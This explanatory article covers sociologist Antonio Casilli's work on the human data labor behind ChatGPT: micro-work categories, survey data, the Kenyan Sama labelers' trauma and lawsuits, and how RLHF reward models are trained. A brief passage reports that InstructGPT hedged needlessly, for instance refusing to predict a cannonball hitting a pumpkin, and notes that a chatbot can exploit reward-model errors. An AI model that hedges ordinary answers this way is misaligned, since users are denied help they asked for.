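# Antonio Casilli on the human work behind ChatGPT and generative AI

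## Who Antonio Casilli is and how he divides up the work behind AI

Antonio Casilli is a professor of sociology at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. He studies the people whose work goes into artificial intelligence (AI), who record voices, label pictures, transcribe speech and check what programs produce. He uses the broad term *digital labor* for paid or unpaid activity on online platforms that produces data and value. *Data work* is the part of digital labor that produces, labels and checks the data AI systems learn from, and checks their output. When platforms split data work into small tasks and pay by the piece, researchers call it *micro-work*.

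Casilli and the sociologist Paola Tubaro co-founded Digital Platform Labor (DiPLab), a research group that surveys and interviews data workers. He also co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor, according to his biography at Platform.coop. His book *En attendant les robots* came out in 2019, and the University of Chicago Press published an English edition, *Waiting for Robots: The Hired Hands of Automation*, in 2025. The title recalls Cavafy's poem "Waiting for the Barbarians" and Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, in which those awaited never arrive. Casilli told Laheurte (2023), in an interview for the French magazine LVSL, that it was originally the title of only the last chapter.

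Casilli's main thesis is that automation moves work out of formal employment, with its contracts, pensions and social insurance, into irregular and badly protected forms, rather than abolishing it. Casilli (2023) made this the headline of an op-ed for the Italian newspaper *Domani*: AI "doesn't destroy jobs, it precarizes them". He dismisses forecasts such as the well-known one that 47% of jobs are open to automation. In *The myth of automation*, he told Arets that forecasters break an occupation into tasks, estimate how many a machine could do, and write off the job if the share is high. In practice, he says, employers tend to give the same people new tasks, and global unemployment has not risen as the forecasts implied.

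Steady employment totals fit the thesis that automation pushes people out of protected work, but they would fit just as well if displaced workers had found ordinary jobs. Showing that the thesis is right would require following workers from one job to the next, and DiPLab's surveys reach people who already do data work. Some of the group's own findings also complicate the thesis. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) reports that graduates in Madagascar often regard data work at a local company as their first step into the formal economy, and that most of them have better social protection there than in the informal sector. In France, over two thirds of respondents used data work to supplement other income, usually a salary.

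### Preparing, verifying, imitating

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sorted micro-work by the stage at which it enters the making of an AI system.

*Preparation* comes before the system runs. Workers generate data, for instance by reading sentences aloud for a voice assistant, or they annotate data that already exist. In one task on the French platform Foule Factory, workers had to mark the tomatoes, carrots and other vegetables in photographs of salads. An unemployed worker of 25 could make no sense of it: "I think everyone knows what a tomato is, I hope". A teacher who did micro-work in her spare time guessed that the client was developing a nutrition app.

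*Verification* comes after the system has gone on sale. A transcriber in France spent six months checking one company's voice assistant. She listened to recordings of users, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, checked them against the assistant's transcriptions and corrected the mistakes. She also tagged background sounds that might explain the errors. Engineers could then use her corrections to retrain the system, so verification overlaps with preparation, which is why Tubaro, Casilli and Coville treat their categories as poles of a continuum.

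*Imitation*, or "impersonation" in the 2020 paper, means that people do what the customer believes a machine is doing. In the best-known case, reported by Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) in *Where does AI come from?*, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, watched security camera images from French retail chains and detected shoplifting themselves. The cameras supposedly recognized the thefts and alerted the guards automatically. The team found this in its own fieldwork, and Casilli says in *ChatGPT and Labor Precarization*, an interview with the Swiss outlet Heidi.news, that he and his colleagues met the workers. In Egypt, a company owner told the team that staff in a Cairo suburb checked the feeds of Chinese face-recognition cameras, but the team could not establish whether the staff were replacing the software or only checking it.

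A company can have people imitate AI without committing fraud. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months to learn which patterns recurred before having the software written. Human operators continued to approve its replies afterwards. A company may also find people cheaper than finishing the software, or keep them in reserve for cases the software cannot handle, as Google did with its telephone assistant Duplex. In 2020 Casilli and his co-authors, relying on press reports, wrote that humans made up to 25% of Duplex's calls. In a German interview, Casilli and Kill's *Je weiter der Ausbau der künstlichen Intelligenz voranschreitet* (2024), he gave about 40%, a figure that includes calls in which humans only helped. He also said in the interview that imitation is fairly common. His examples make that plausible, but individual cases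 cannot show how often it happens.

All of these examples predate ChatGPT, and a chatbot needs people at somewhat different points. Its developer begins with *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text by working through a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The developer also has to filter out abusive or illegal material. It can screen the training text or the chatbot's output with a *toxicity classifier*, a separate model that learns to recognize such material from examples that people have labeled. A pre-trained model continues a text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant, so the developer adjusts it using example answers that people write and comparisons that *raters* make between the model's own answers. Adjusting the model with those comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Checking continues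 after release, when paid testers look for failures and users mark answers as good or bad.

In Casilli's scheme, labeling and rating both count as preparation, and checks after release count as verification. Pre-training fits less well because nobody needs to label the text. The model learns to predict the next word, and the text already contains it. Casilli blurred this in the German interview when he connected the "pre-trained" in GPT with a data set that people had annotated. People write the text and help to clean it, but most of the annotation a chatbot requires is done for filtering and adjustment. The 2020 scheme was also drawn up without raters in mind. Casilli and his co-authors thought reinforcement learning was practicable only in domains such as games, where a simulation can supply the data.

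### From the driver to the user

Casilli also places data workers in a larger group, between gig workers and ordinary users. Gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, are visible in the street, while data workers are mostly out of sight and ordinary users are unpaid. He told Laheurte that the visible platform jobs are only the tip of an iceberg, and that across the whole group, platforms cut the activity into small tasks and the activity produces data.

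Casilli (2025) makes the argument most concretely in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*. Drivers and couriers generate the data that companies use to train autonomous vehicles and delivery drones. Labelers tag images and filter text. People who post online supply the writing and video from which generative AI learns. He wrote the piece after Uber announced in October 2025 that its American drivers could earn money between rides by doing small digital tasks, such as uploading photos to train AI models. Casilli took this as the moment when the forms of digital labor officially merged. The announcement shows a company offering gig work and data work to the same person through the same app, but both are paid, so it lends little support to the claim about users.

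Casilli had made that claim about ChatGPT in an interview with Laheurte in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release. He argued that the excitement around ChatGPT was a marketing operation that had brought OpenAI a largely unpaid workforce to test its product. He said users who reported a bad answer were improving the system, and he placed them on the same continuum as the Kenyan workers who had labeled text for OpenAI and the people hired to write and debug snippets of code for it. He concluded that ChatGPT was above all an enterprise of living human labor. Arets relays the more general claim that anyone who likes a post, or solves a picture puzzle to prove they are human, is training somebody's AI.

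But using a service seems different from being employed. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and marks the answer as wrong has no contract or boss, gets a recipe in return, and can stop at any time. Laheurte raised a version of this objection when he asked whether platforms do away with the line between work and leisure. Casilli answered that platforms try to increase both at once. People may take a slightly perverse pleasure in playing along with the chatbot, but they are still testing it. He also thinks people are reluctant to call such activity work, and he describes it as "inconspicuous labor", a play on "conspicuous consumption". For example, a journalist with insecure work would rather be a blogger, and a television presenter who cannot find a job becomes an influencer. Calling the work pleasure makes the insecurity look less serious than it is.

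That answers the point about enjoyment well enough, since plenty of employees like their jobs, but it is a weaker answer to the point about dependence. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) found that about three quarters of the Egyptian data workers they surveyed needed platform income to pay their bills, whereas a ChatGPT user loses very little by closing the window. Casilli concedes part of this. He told Laheurte that the difference between unpaid users and people who earn a fraction of a cent per task seems small but is worth stressing, and he doubts that digital workers form a single class. Users do work for OpenAI under his definition of digital labor, which requires only that they produce data and value, but it does not follow that OpenAI owes them what an employer owes its staff. The value of their labor is also an open question, because a complaint about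 an answer improves a later model only if the company uses it in training.

### What DiPLab has counted

DiPLab began its research in France and then extended it to countries where the work is outsourced. Where data workers are active online, the team publishes its questionnaire as a paid task on a micro-work platform and invites some respondents to a longer interview. The French questionnaire took about 25 minutes and covered schooling, family, income, other jobs and the last task the person had done. In Madagascar, where expensive internet connections keep many people from working at home, the researchers did most of the study in person and observed work at four companies. According to *Making Data* (2024), they started the Brazilian study by following 24 WhatsApp and Facebook groups.

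| Place | Fieldwork | Questionnaires | Other evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2018–19 | 908 | 92 interviews with workers, tech companies and data service providers | Tubaro and colleagues, 2025 |
| Madagascar | 2020–22 | 294 | 215 interviews, 180 of them with workers; observation at four companies | Tubaro and colleagues, 2025 |
| Spain and 17 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America | 2020–22 | 2,428 | 58 interviews | Tubaro and colleagues, 2025 |
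| Brazil | 2020–23 | 477 | 15 interviews; 24 online groups | Casilli and colleagues; *Making Data* |
| Egypt | 2024–25 | 639 | Ten focus groups with 26 participants | Raymond and colleagues |

That makes about 4,700 questionnaires from 22 countries. The counts vary slightly between publications, most of all for Madagascar, where Casilli and colleagues reported 147 interviews in 2024 and 215 in 2025. On the demand side, a 2024 report that Casilli co-wrote for The Left, a group in the European Parliament, cites an earlier survey of more than 4,000 small and medium-sized businesses in two European countries, in which up to three in four knew of micro-work platforms.

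These are large numbers for a hidden workforce, but they do not come from a random sample. The questionnaires reached people who were active on particular platforms and willing to take a survey task. The methods also varied, so Tubaro and colleagues rule out strict comparisons between countries. The material is still good evidence of what tasks exist, who does them and under what conditions.

It is much weaker on who ends up using the work. The man who circled tomatoes did not know what his work was for, and clients often prefer that workers not know. In Egypt, 385 respondents had worked on Microsoft's UHRS platform, which links them to a company but does not identify the model they helped to train. Sometimes a single worker's testimony reveals more, as when the transcriber's account let the team trace her job through several intermediaries to the American company that sold the voice assistant.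 A journalist working with the Pulitzer Center picked out about 30 computer vision companies from a list of 771 French AI startups, then used research by two of Casilli's colleagues, Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet, to trace the outsourced data training of many French AI companies to Madagascar.

The questionnaires are also limited as evidence about ChatGPT, because roughly three quarters of them come from studies that began before its release in November 2022. Only the Brazilian and Egyptian surveys are clearly later. The questionnaires do establish that OpenAI could recruit from an already large labor market. Casilli told Heidi.news that his information about the Kenyans recruited by OpenAI's contractor comes from *Time* magazine.

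## The Kenyan workers who labeled abusive text for OpenAI

Casilli relies on the *Time* investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) by Billy Perrigo, a correspondent for the magazine. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and its contractor Sama, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI and Sama confirmed the outline of the story, but Sama disputed some of the figures.

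GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and it tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo estimated that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to go through the text by hand. So OpenAI borrowed a method from Facebook and other social media companies. It sent out passages of abusive text for people to label by type of abuse, and used the labels to train a toxicity classifier. OpenAI later built the classifier into ChatGPT, where it could block an abusive answer before the user saw it.

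Workers in Nairobi produced the labels for Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama signed three contracts with OpenAI in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. Sama divided around three dozen people into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail. Some were also hard to classify. In March 2022, a labeler could not tell whether a story that began with a rape, and later became ambiguous about consent, should count as sexual violence. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document that records her question contains no answer.

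OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. The junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior labelers who checked their work could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It said the $12.50 also had to cover its premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

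Accounts of the workload differ more sharply. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama put the number at 70, or nearly eight minutes each. *It's destroyed me completely*, a *Guardian* report by Rowe (2023), gives a third figure. Mophat Okinyi, a former member of the team, recalled up to 700 passages a day, or one every 46 seconds. That is possible if the passages were 100 words long, which would mean reading about 130 words a minute, but not if they were 1,000 words long. Rowe also puts the number of moderators at 51 rather than three dozen. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

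Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early, and accounts of why differ. In February it had begun a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which a billing document classed as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then stopped the pilot and canceled its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Managers gave the workers a different reason, an exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook that *Time* had published on February 14. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. In 2023 Sama told Rowe that it had wanted to concentrate on computer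 vision.

Most of the labelers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Managers said they did not want to expose staff to such material again. One worker told Perrigo the labelers had replied that they provided for their families with this work.

Both companies say that OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000, and OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that would buy 12,000 hours, or about 37 shifts for each of 36 people. The contracts were small for a company reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion by January 2023. But OpenAI does not name its contractors, and other firms may have supplied labels for the same classifier.

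### Casilli's reading of the case

Casilli told Heidi.news in May 2023 that generative AI needs much the same micro-work as social networks, and he pointed to *Time*'s earlier findings about Sama's Facebook moderators. He argued that recommendation algorithms and ChatGPT train in similar ways, since one predicts the next purchase and the other predicts the next word. Perrigo's reporting supports the comparison more firmly, because OpenAI adopted Facebook's method of detecting abuse and bought its labels from Sama, Facebook's supplier. The jobs still differ somewhat, since a Facebook moderator decides whether a post stays online, whereas the OpenAI labelers' decisions served only as examples for a program.

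Casilli also warned against treating Sama as typical. He called it a small platform outside the center of the market and named Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge as bigger suppliers. In Casilli and Kill's January 2024 interview, he described the Kenyans as one group among many. Relaying others' findings rather than his own fieldwork, he said internal OpenAI documents showed that the company had also recruited in South Africa, the Philippines, India, Turkey and the United States.

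Sama was small compared with Appen and TELUS, to which Casilli attributes several million workers each. Rowe puts its workforce in Kenya at more than 3,500. Calling Sama a "platform" is misleading, because the OpenAI labelers worked shifts in an office for a monthly salary. They did data work, but not micro-work in the usual sense of small tasks at piece rates. Their jobs were formal but lasted only as long as a foreign client's contract.

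Casilli was less careful with the details. In April 2023 he told Laheurte that OpenAI had for years been recruiting Kenyans at $1 an hour to select answers and tag content. Perrigo documents about five months of work at a take-home wage of at least $1.32 an hour. In the German interview Casilli cited the Kenyans as proof that ChatGPT still depended on people who constantly train and moderate it, but Sama's teams had finished eight months before ChatGPT came out. Other people may well have been doing such work in 2024, but the Kenyan contract isn't evidence of it.

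"Selecting answers" is the more serious mistake, because it describes a different job. A person who labels text for a classifier reads a passage and decides which category of abuse it belongs to, if any, under the client's rules. From these decisions, the classifier learns to estimate whether a new passage belongs in the same category. It can block a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't write answers or change the chatbot. In RLHF, raters compare the chatbot's answers, and their choices change how it responds. A rater may be judging the accuracy or tone of a reply about cooking, while the labelers in Nairobi worked on passages about violence, hatred and sexual abuse.

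Perrigo does not report that workers at Sama ranked answers, but press accounts make it easy to confuse that task with labeling abusive text. Rowe describes Okinyi as a former content moderator for ChatGPT who read disturbing passages "while moderating ChatGPT", although OpenAI had not yet released the product. The difference is important to Casilli's larger argument because the Nairobi contract is evidence that OpenAI needed people to make ChatGPT presentable, but not that Kenyans trained it to hold a conversation.

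His statement of May 2023 is closer to the record. He said that the Kenyans had "filtered the data at the source" to keep the worst web text out of ChatGPT's model. The workers could not have done this directly, since even 100,000 passages of 1,000 words would total 100 million words, less than 0.1 percent of GPT-3's training text. But they did supply examples from which a program could learn to filter. OpenAI told Perrigo that their work had also helped remove toxic data from the training sets of tools like ChatGPT, which indirectly supports Casilli. OpenAI did not say whether those included the training set of the first ChatGPT. The use Perrigo describes in most detail is checking answers before they reach the user, which filters the model's output rather than its training data.

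### "Machine unlearning"

Casilli later called this kind of work "machine unlearning" in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, an interview from August 2026. Workers flag material that a company does not want its model to reproduce, such as illegal or disturbing images. He thinks this goes beyond censorship, because the workers are teaching the machine not to see certain things and to remove them from its database.

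In computer science, the phrase means removing the influence of particular data from a model already trained on them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and one patient then withdraws consent. Deleting the record from the hospital's files is not enough, because the record has already affected the numbers inside the model. The developer can retrain the model without that record, which is expensive, or look for a cheaper procedure that gives nearly the same result.

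The Nairobi labelers did almost the reverse, because their labels taught a classifier to recognize abuse. If the developer uses the classifier to clean a training set, the chatbot never learns the abusive text and has nothing to unlearn. If the developer uses it to block answers, the chatbot keeps whatever it has learned. Casilli's phrase conveys the purpose of the work well enough, but readers who take it in the technical sense will wrongly think that a model has forgotten something.

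Casilli also applies the term "machine unlearning" outside moderation. He told Democracy Now! that his team had met people who do this work for other kinds of AI. Someone training a surgical system has to go through bloody images, and someone training a self-driving car has to look at accidents. He believes that both can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). These examples do not fit his own definition, because the workers are teaching the machine to recognize blood, tissue and wrecked cars. Like moderators, they are exposed to disturbing images, so an employer that offers counseling only to "moderators" would leave them out. However, Casilli described no individual cases and gave no figures.

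In 2024 Casilli had put more weight on the differences between jobs. He told Kill that the risk of mental illness varies between kinds of micro-work. It is highest for content moderators, because they may have to classify thousands of violent or pornographic images a day, but he added that their work is not representative of micro-work as a whole. This is compatible with what he said in 2026, since a few annotators may have to look at crashes while most mark vegetables or correct transcripts. But it also implies that the best-known example of data work behind ChatGPT is not typical.

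### Harm to moderators

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They were entitled to counseling, but they said the sessions did not help and were rare because of the pressure to produce. Two said Sama had offered them only group sessions. Sama denied this and said staff could see licensed therapists individually at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have individual counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited.

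Okinyi told Rowe that after reading about rapists, he began to imagine threatening things about the people around him and to avoid them. His wife, who was pregnant, told him he had changed, and she left him. When the contract ended, Sama offered another labeler, Alex Kairu, a job labeling images of cars, but Kairu's mental health was getting worse, and he wished somebody had asked how he was. Okinyi is also proud of the work. He thinks of the ChatGPT users he has protected and compares himself to a soldier who takes bullets for other people.

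Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya, gives her testimony in Henri Poulain's documentary *In the Belly of AI*, which Casilli co-wrote. After days of watching murders, rapes and corpses, she had nightmares and could not sleep. She became depressed and afraid of crowds, and quit her job. She was still in therapy when she spoke to the filmmakers. She said that colleagues had insomnia, anxiety and PTSD. Makira did not name the clients because she had signed a secrecy agreement and believed that breaking it would mean more than ten years in prison. Nothing in her testimony connects her with ChatGPT, and she describes watching such material, whereas workers on the ChatGPT project read text.

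The film also addresses the industry's charitable image. Sama has marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company that has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. In the trailer, an interviewer asks Kenyan data workers whether a similar claim by an unnamed AI company is true. They say it is not, and one calls it manipulation.

Another Kenyan, Michael Geoffrey Asia, gives his account in 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. He spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data-labeling company. He then worked a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots, an example of what Casilli calls imitation, and switched between personas as an algorithm assigned them. He developed insomnia and PTSD and lost the ability to respond sexually to his wife.

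All these people chose to speak, and some were seeking redress, so their accounts can't be used to estimate what share of labelers became ill. But they describe similar symptoms after different kinds of work, and Sama's own managers cited the danger of the material when they ended the OpenAI project. There is much less evidence for Casilli's claim about deaths. He told Democracy Now! that some workers had killed themselves or died in mysterious ways "somehow connected to their activity", and that his team was documenting such deaths, especially in Kenya, and working with the families. He named no cases and gave no number, and any such deaths may have had other causes.

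### Petition, lawsuits and unions

Four former ChatGPT labelers, including Okinyi and Kairu, petitioned the Kenyan government in 2023 to investigate their treatment. According to Rowe, they said nobody had adequately warned them about the material. They asked for a law on outsourcing harmful technology work, and for existing law to recognize exposure to such content as an occupational hazard. They also wanted an inquiry into the labor ministry's failure to protect young Kenyans from outsourcing companies. The ministry and OpenAI declined to comment. Cori Crider, director of Foxglove, a British legal organization that supported the petitioners, did not expect the government to respond soon.

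The main lawsuits concern Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator at Sama, began a case in May 2022, according to BHRRC, an organization that tracks companies' human rights records. Others sued after Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023. They said that their dismissal was unlawful and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta replied that it was not their employer and that a Kenyan labor court had no power over a foreign company. BHRRC reports that a judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case. In September 2024 Foxglove announced that Meta had lost its appeal and that 185 former moderators could go to trial.

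These rulings have had limited practical effect. In an account published by Tech Policy Press, a speaker said that the court had ordered the contractors to keep paying salaries while the case went on, and that Sama and Meta had violated its orders. In another Tech Policy Press article, from 2024, a former moderator wrote that the workers had scattered across the continent and were still waiting for their money, and that President William Ruto had recently helped to open Sama's new Nairobi headquarters. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion piece about a separate case, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

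More claims have followed. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni describes a suit seeking about 120 million shillings for each moderator. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply. In *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, Nabiswa writes that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their working conditions.

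Casilli told Kill in 2024 that courts were the only place where micro-workers were really seen and heard. He said that distance makes it hard for them to organize, and that the public would not understand what demonstrating micro-workers did for a living. Organizing was easier for Nairobi's moderators than for people who work alone at home, because many of them knew one another from the office. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what BHRRC calls the first union of content moderators in Africa. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, reported on the same alliance across companies. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which has held a recruiting event in a Nairobi park and campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care and against strict secrecy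 agreements.

Sama, the company at the center of these disputes, stopped moderating Facebook in 2023 but still had other work from Meta. When it lost that contract, it announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November 2026, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. Workers who win in court may therefore recover little from Sama, and much will depend on whether judges hold Meta responsible for people it never formally employed.

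The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, addressed this problem in a statement the same month. It called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). The organization argued that the present system leaves workers to pursue a contractor rather than the company that benefits from their work.

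## The people who rate answers, and whether AI will need more of them

The labels from Nairobi taught a program to recognize abuse. A chatbot also has to learn what a good answer looks like, so companies hire raters to teach it. OpenAI described this work in detail in a 2022 paper about InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adjusted to follow instructions. When it released ChatGPT later that year, OpenAI said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

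### How a ranking changes a chatbot

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with a pre-trained GPT-3. Contractors wrote sample answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. For each new prompt, a contractor then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst.

OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores an answer to a given prompt. Training splits each ranking into pairs, so four answers make six pairs and nine answers make 36. If r₁ is the score of the answer the rater preferred and r₂ the score of the other, the reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), averaged over all the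 pairs.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives a time, the other discusses the history of poultry farming, and the rater prefers the first. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the estimated probability that the rater would choose the first is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the rater had preferred the poultry answer, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of about 0.31 and a loss of about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model slightly after each batch of comparisons so that its scores fit the raters' choices better. If the gap in favor of the first answer grew to 2, the loss would fall to about 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so it would be the same for scores of 101.2 and 100.4 as for 1.2 and 0.4.

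In the last step, the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer instead of a person, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model trained on sample answers, because it could otherwise learn to exploit errors in the reward model. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these scored attempts on about 31,000 prompts. RLHF therefore already saves labor, since people judge only a limited number of answers.

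The raters' instructions can affect the chatbot in unintended ways. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. It replied, for example, that there was no way to predict accurately what would happen when asked about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin at high speed. Most comparisons were judged by just one contractor each, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

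The ratings still had a large effect. Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3 itself. A separate group who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT's main training run used less than 2% of the computing needed to pre-train GPT-3. In a magazine report excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the AI researcher Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of current models, and argued that companies deliberately play it down. Casilli says much the same about human work in general, and the InstructGPT results support him on the stage after pre-training.

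### OpenAI's 40 contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which supplies labeled data. To select them, it had candidates flag sensitive passages and rank answers, and measured how often they agreed with its researchers. The rough cutoff was 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, with a rough cutoff of 6, and candidates named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with the contractors and answer their questions in a shared chat room. The paper's acknowledgments list the contractors by name.

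Most of them lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the others included an Albanian, an Indian and a Zimbabwean. About nine in ten had a university degree.

The training data included about 13,000 prompts with sample answers and 33,000 with ranked answers. Contractors wrote most of the prompts in the first set and customers wrote most of those in the second, though OpenAI turned some of the contractors' instructions into several examples each. The rankings give between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers, minus ties. The 31,000 prompts for the last step all came from customers and needed no labels.

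An earlier OpenAI project, which trained GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser, had a similar workforce. According to *WebGPT* (2021), 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI produced the data, and the five most productive supplied about half of it. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI paid them by the hour and did not think the work would be easy to split into much simpler tasks, so this data work was hardly micro-work.

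These papers confirm part of what Casilli told Heidi.news about OpenAI's larger suppliers, whose workers he placed in the Philippines, South Africa, Turkey and India. Two of the three companies he named, Upwork and Scale AI, supplied workers for InstructGPT, and the Philippines was one of the main countries they came from. The paper does not mention Lionbridge, and nobody in the survey was South African or Turkish. But the survey covered only 19 people who worked on one model, so it doesn't show whom OpenAI hired for others, and ChatGPT may have needed a much bigger team.

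The papers fit less well with Casilli's argument about model size. He told Heidi.news that generative AI relies on oversized models, which need masses of data and therefore masses of workers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, the largest more than 100 times the size of the smallest. It used the same reward model for all three, so the largest needed no more rankings than the smallest.

Casilli described a more direct link between his fieldwork and ChatGPT in Leiderfarb, *AI depends on millions of poor micro-workers*, an interview for the Portuguese weekly *Expresso*. He said he had recently visited a company in Madagascar that worked on "ChatGPT-related tasks", but did not say what the tasks were or who had ordered them. The staff may have been rating answers for OpenAI, but they could equally have been checking a product that another company had built on ChatGPT.

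### What "pre-trained" means

Casilli explained to Leiderfarb his claim that the "pre-trained" in GPT refers to annotated data. He said that Common Crawl, an organization that collects web pages, supplied the raw data, and thousands of micro-workers then annotated it, confirming, for example, that one book was about science in the 17th century and another about the pirates of the Caribbean. In Casilli and Kill's interview, he said that workers also train systems like ChatGPT by completing hundreds of unfinished sentences, such as adding "day" to "Today is a beautiful".

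Pre-training doesn't depend on either task, though people may well do both. A developer can take the sentence "Today is a beautiful day" from a web page, show the model the first four words, have it estimate the probability of each possible next word, and compare the estimate with the actual word, "day". At one word every five seconds, 1,000 people working full time would need about 200 years to supply 300 billion words, roughly the amount of text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise places paid annotators at the later stage of collecting feedback.

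Human judgment does affect which text a model is trained on. People can label examples for a filter, as the Nairobi workers did, and a developer could buy topic labels for a collection of books. OpenAI also used the judgments of unpaid Reddit users. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, it gathered web pages that users of the forum had linked to and other users had voted up. It later used that collection as one of its examples of good text when filtering Common Crawl for GPT-3. The use of Reddit links and votes is better evidence for Casilli's argument about unpaid users than for his claim about thousands of hired annotators.

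### Will AI need more people?

Casilli and Kill's January 2024 interview is headlined, in translation, "The further artificial intelligence advances, the greater the need for human labor." Casilli's main reason was that AI systems cannot train or check themselves, despite what the industry promises. He also pointed to the market, which had grown, partly because of the pandemic, from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and two or three competitors to a complicated network of platforms and subcontractors.

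In 2023, Casilli had given Heidi.news further reasons why AI will keep needing human workers. A chatbot is designed to produce plausible text rather than true text, so it will always make things up in new ways, and somebody will have to check the facts. A voice assistant for Quebec, Belgium and Switzerland needs testers who know how people speak in each place. Misuse creates work too, since spammers can pay people to write thousands of prompts and pick the ones that work best.

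These are good reasons to expect that some human work will remain, but they don't show that the total will grow. That depends on whether new uses of AI create human work faster than developers find ways to avoid it, and developers have found several since 2022.

One alternative to human raters is to let a model do the rating. The developer writes down principles, shows a model two answers and asks which one follows the principles better, then trains the reward model on those choices. Anthropic introduced a version of this, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The company used AI comparisons to make its chatbot less harmful but still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

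Another is to have a program check the answers and reward the correct ones. For a math problem with a known solution, the program compares the chatbot's result with that solution. For a coding task, it runs the chatbot's code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model largely in this way and published the method in January 2025. People still have to write the problems and tests, but the developer can reuse them for any number of attempts. DeepSeek then had R1 produce hundreds of thousands of examples and used them to train smaller models. Such machine-written examples, called *synthetic data*, replace sample answers that people would otherwise have to write.

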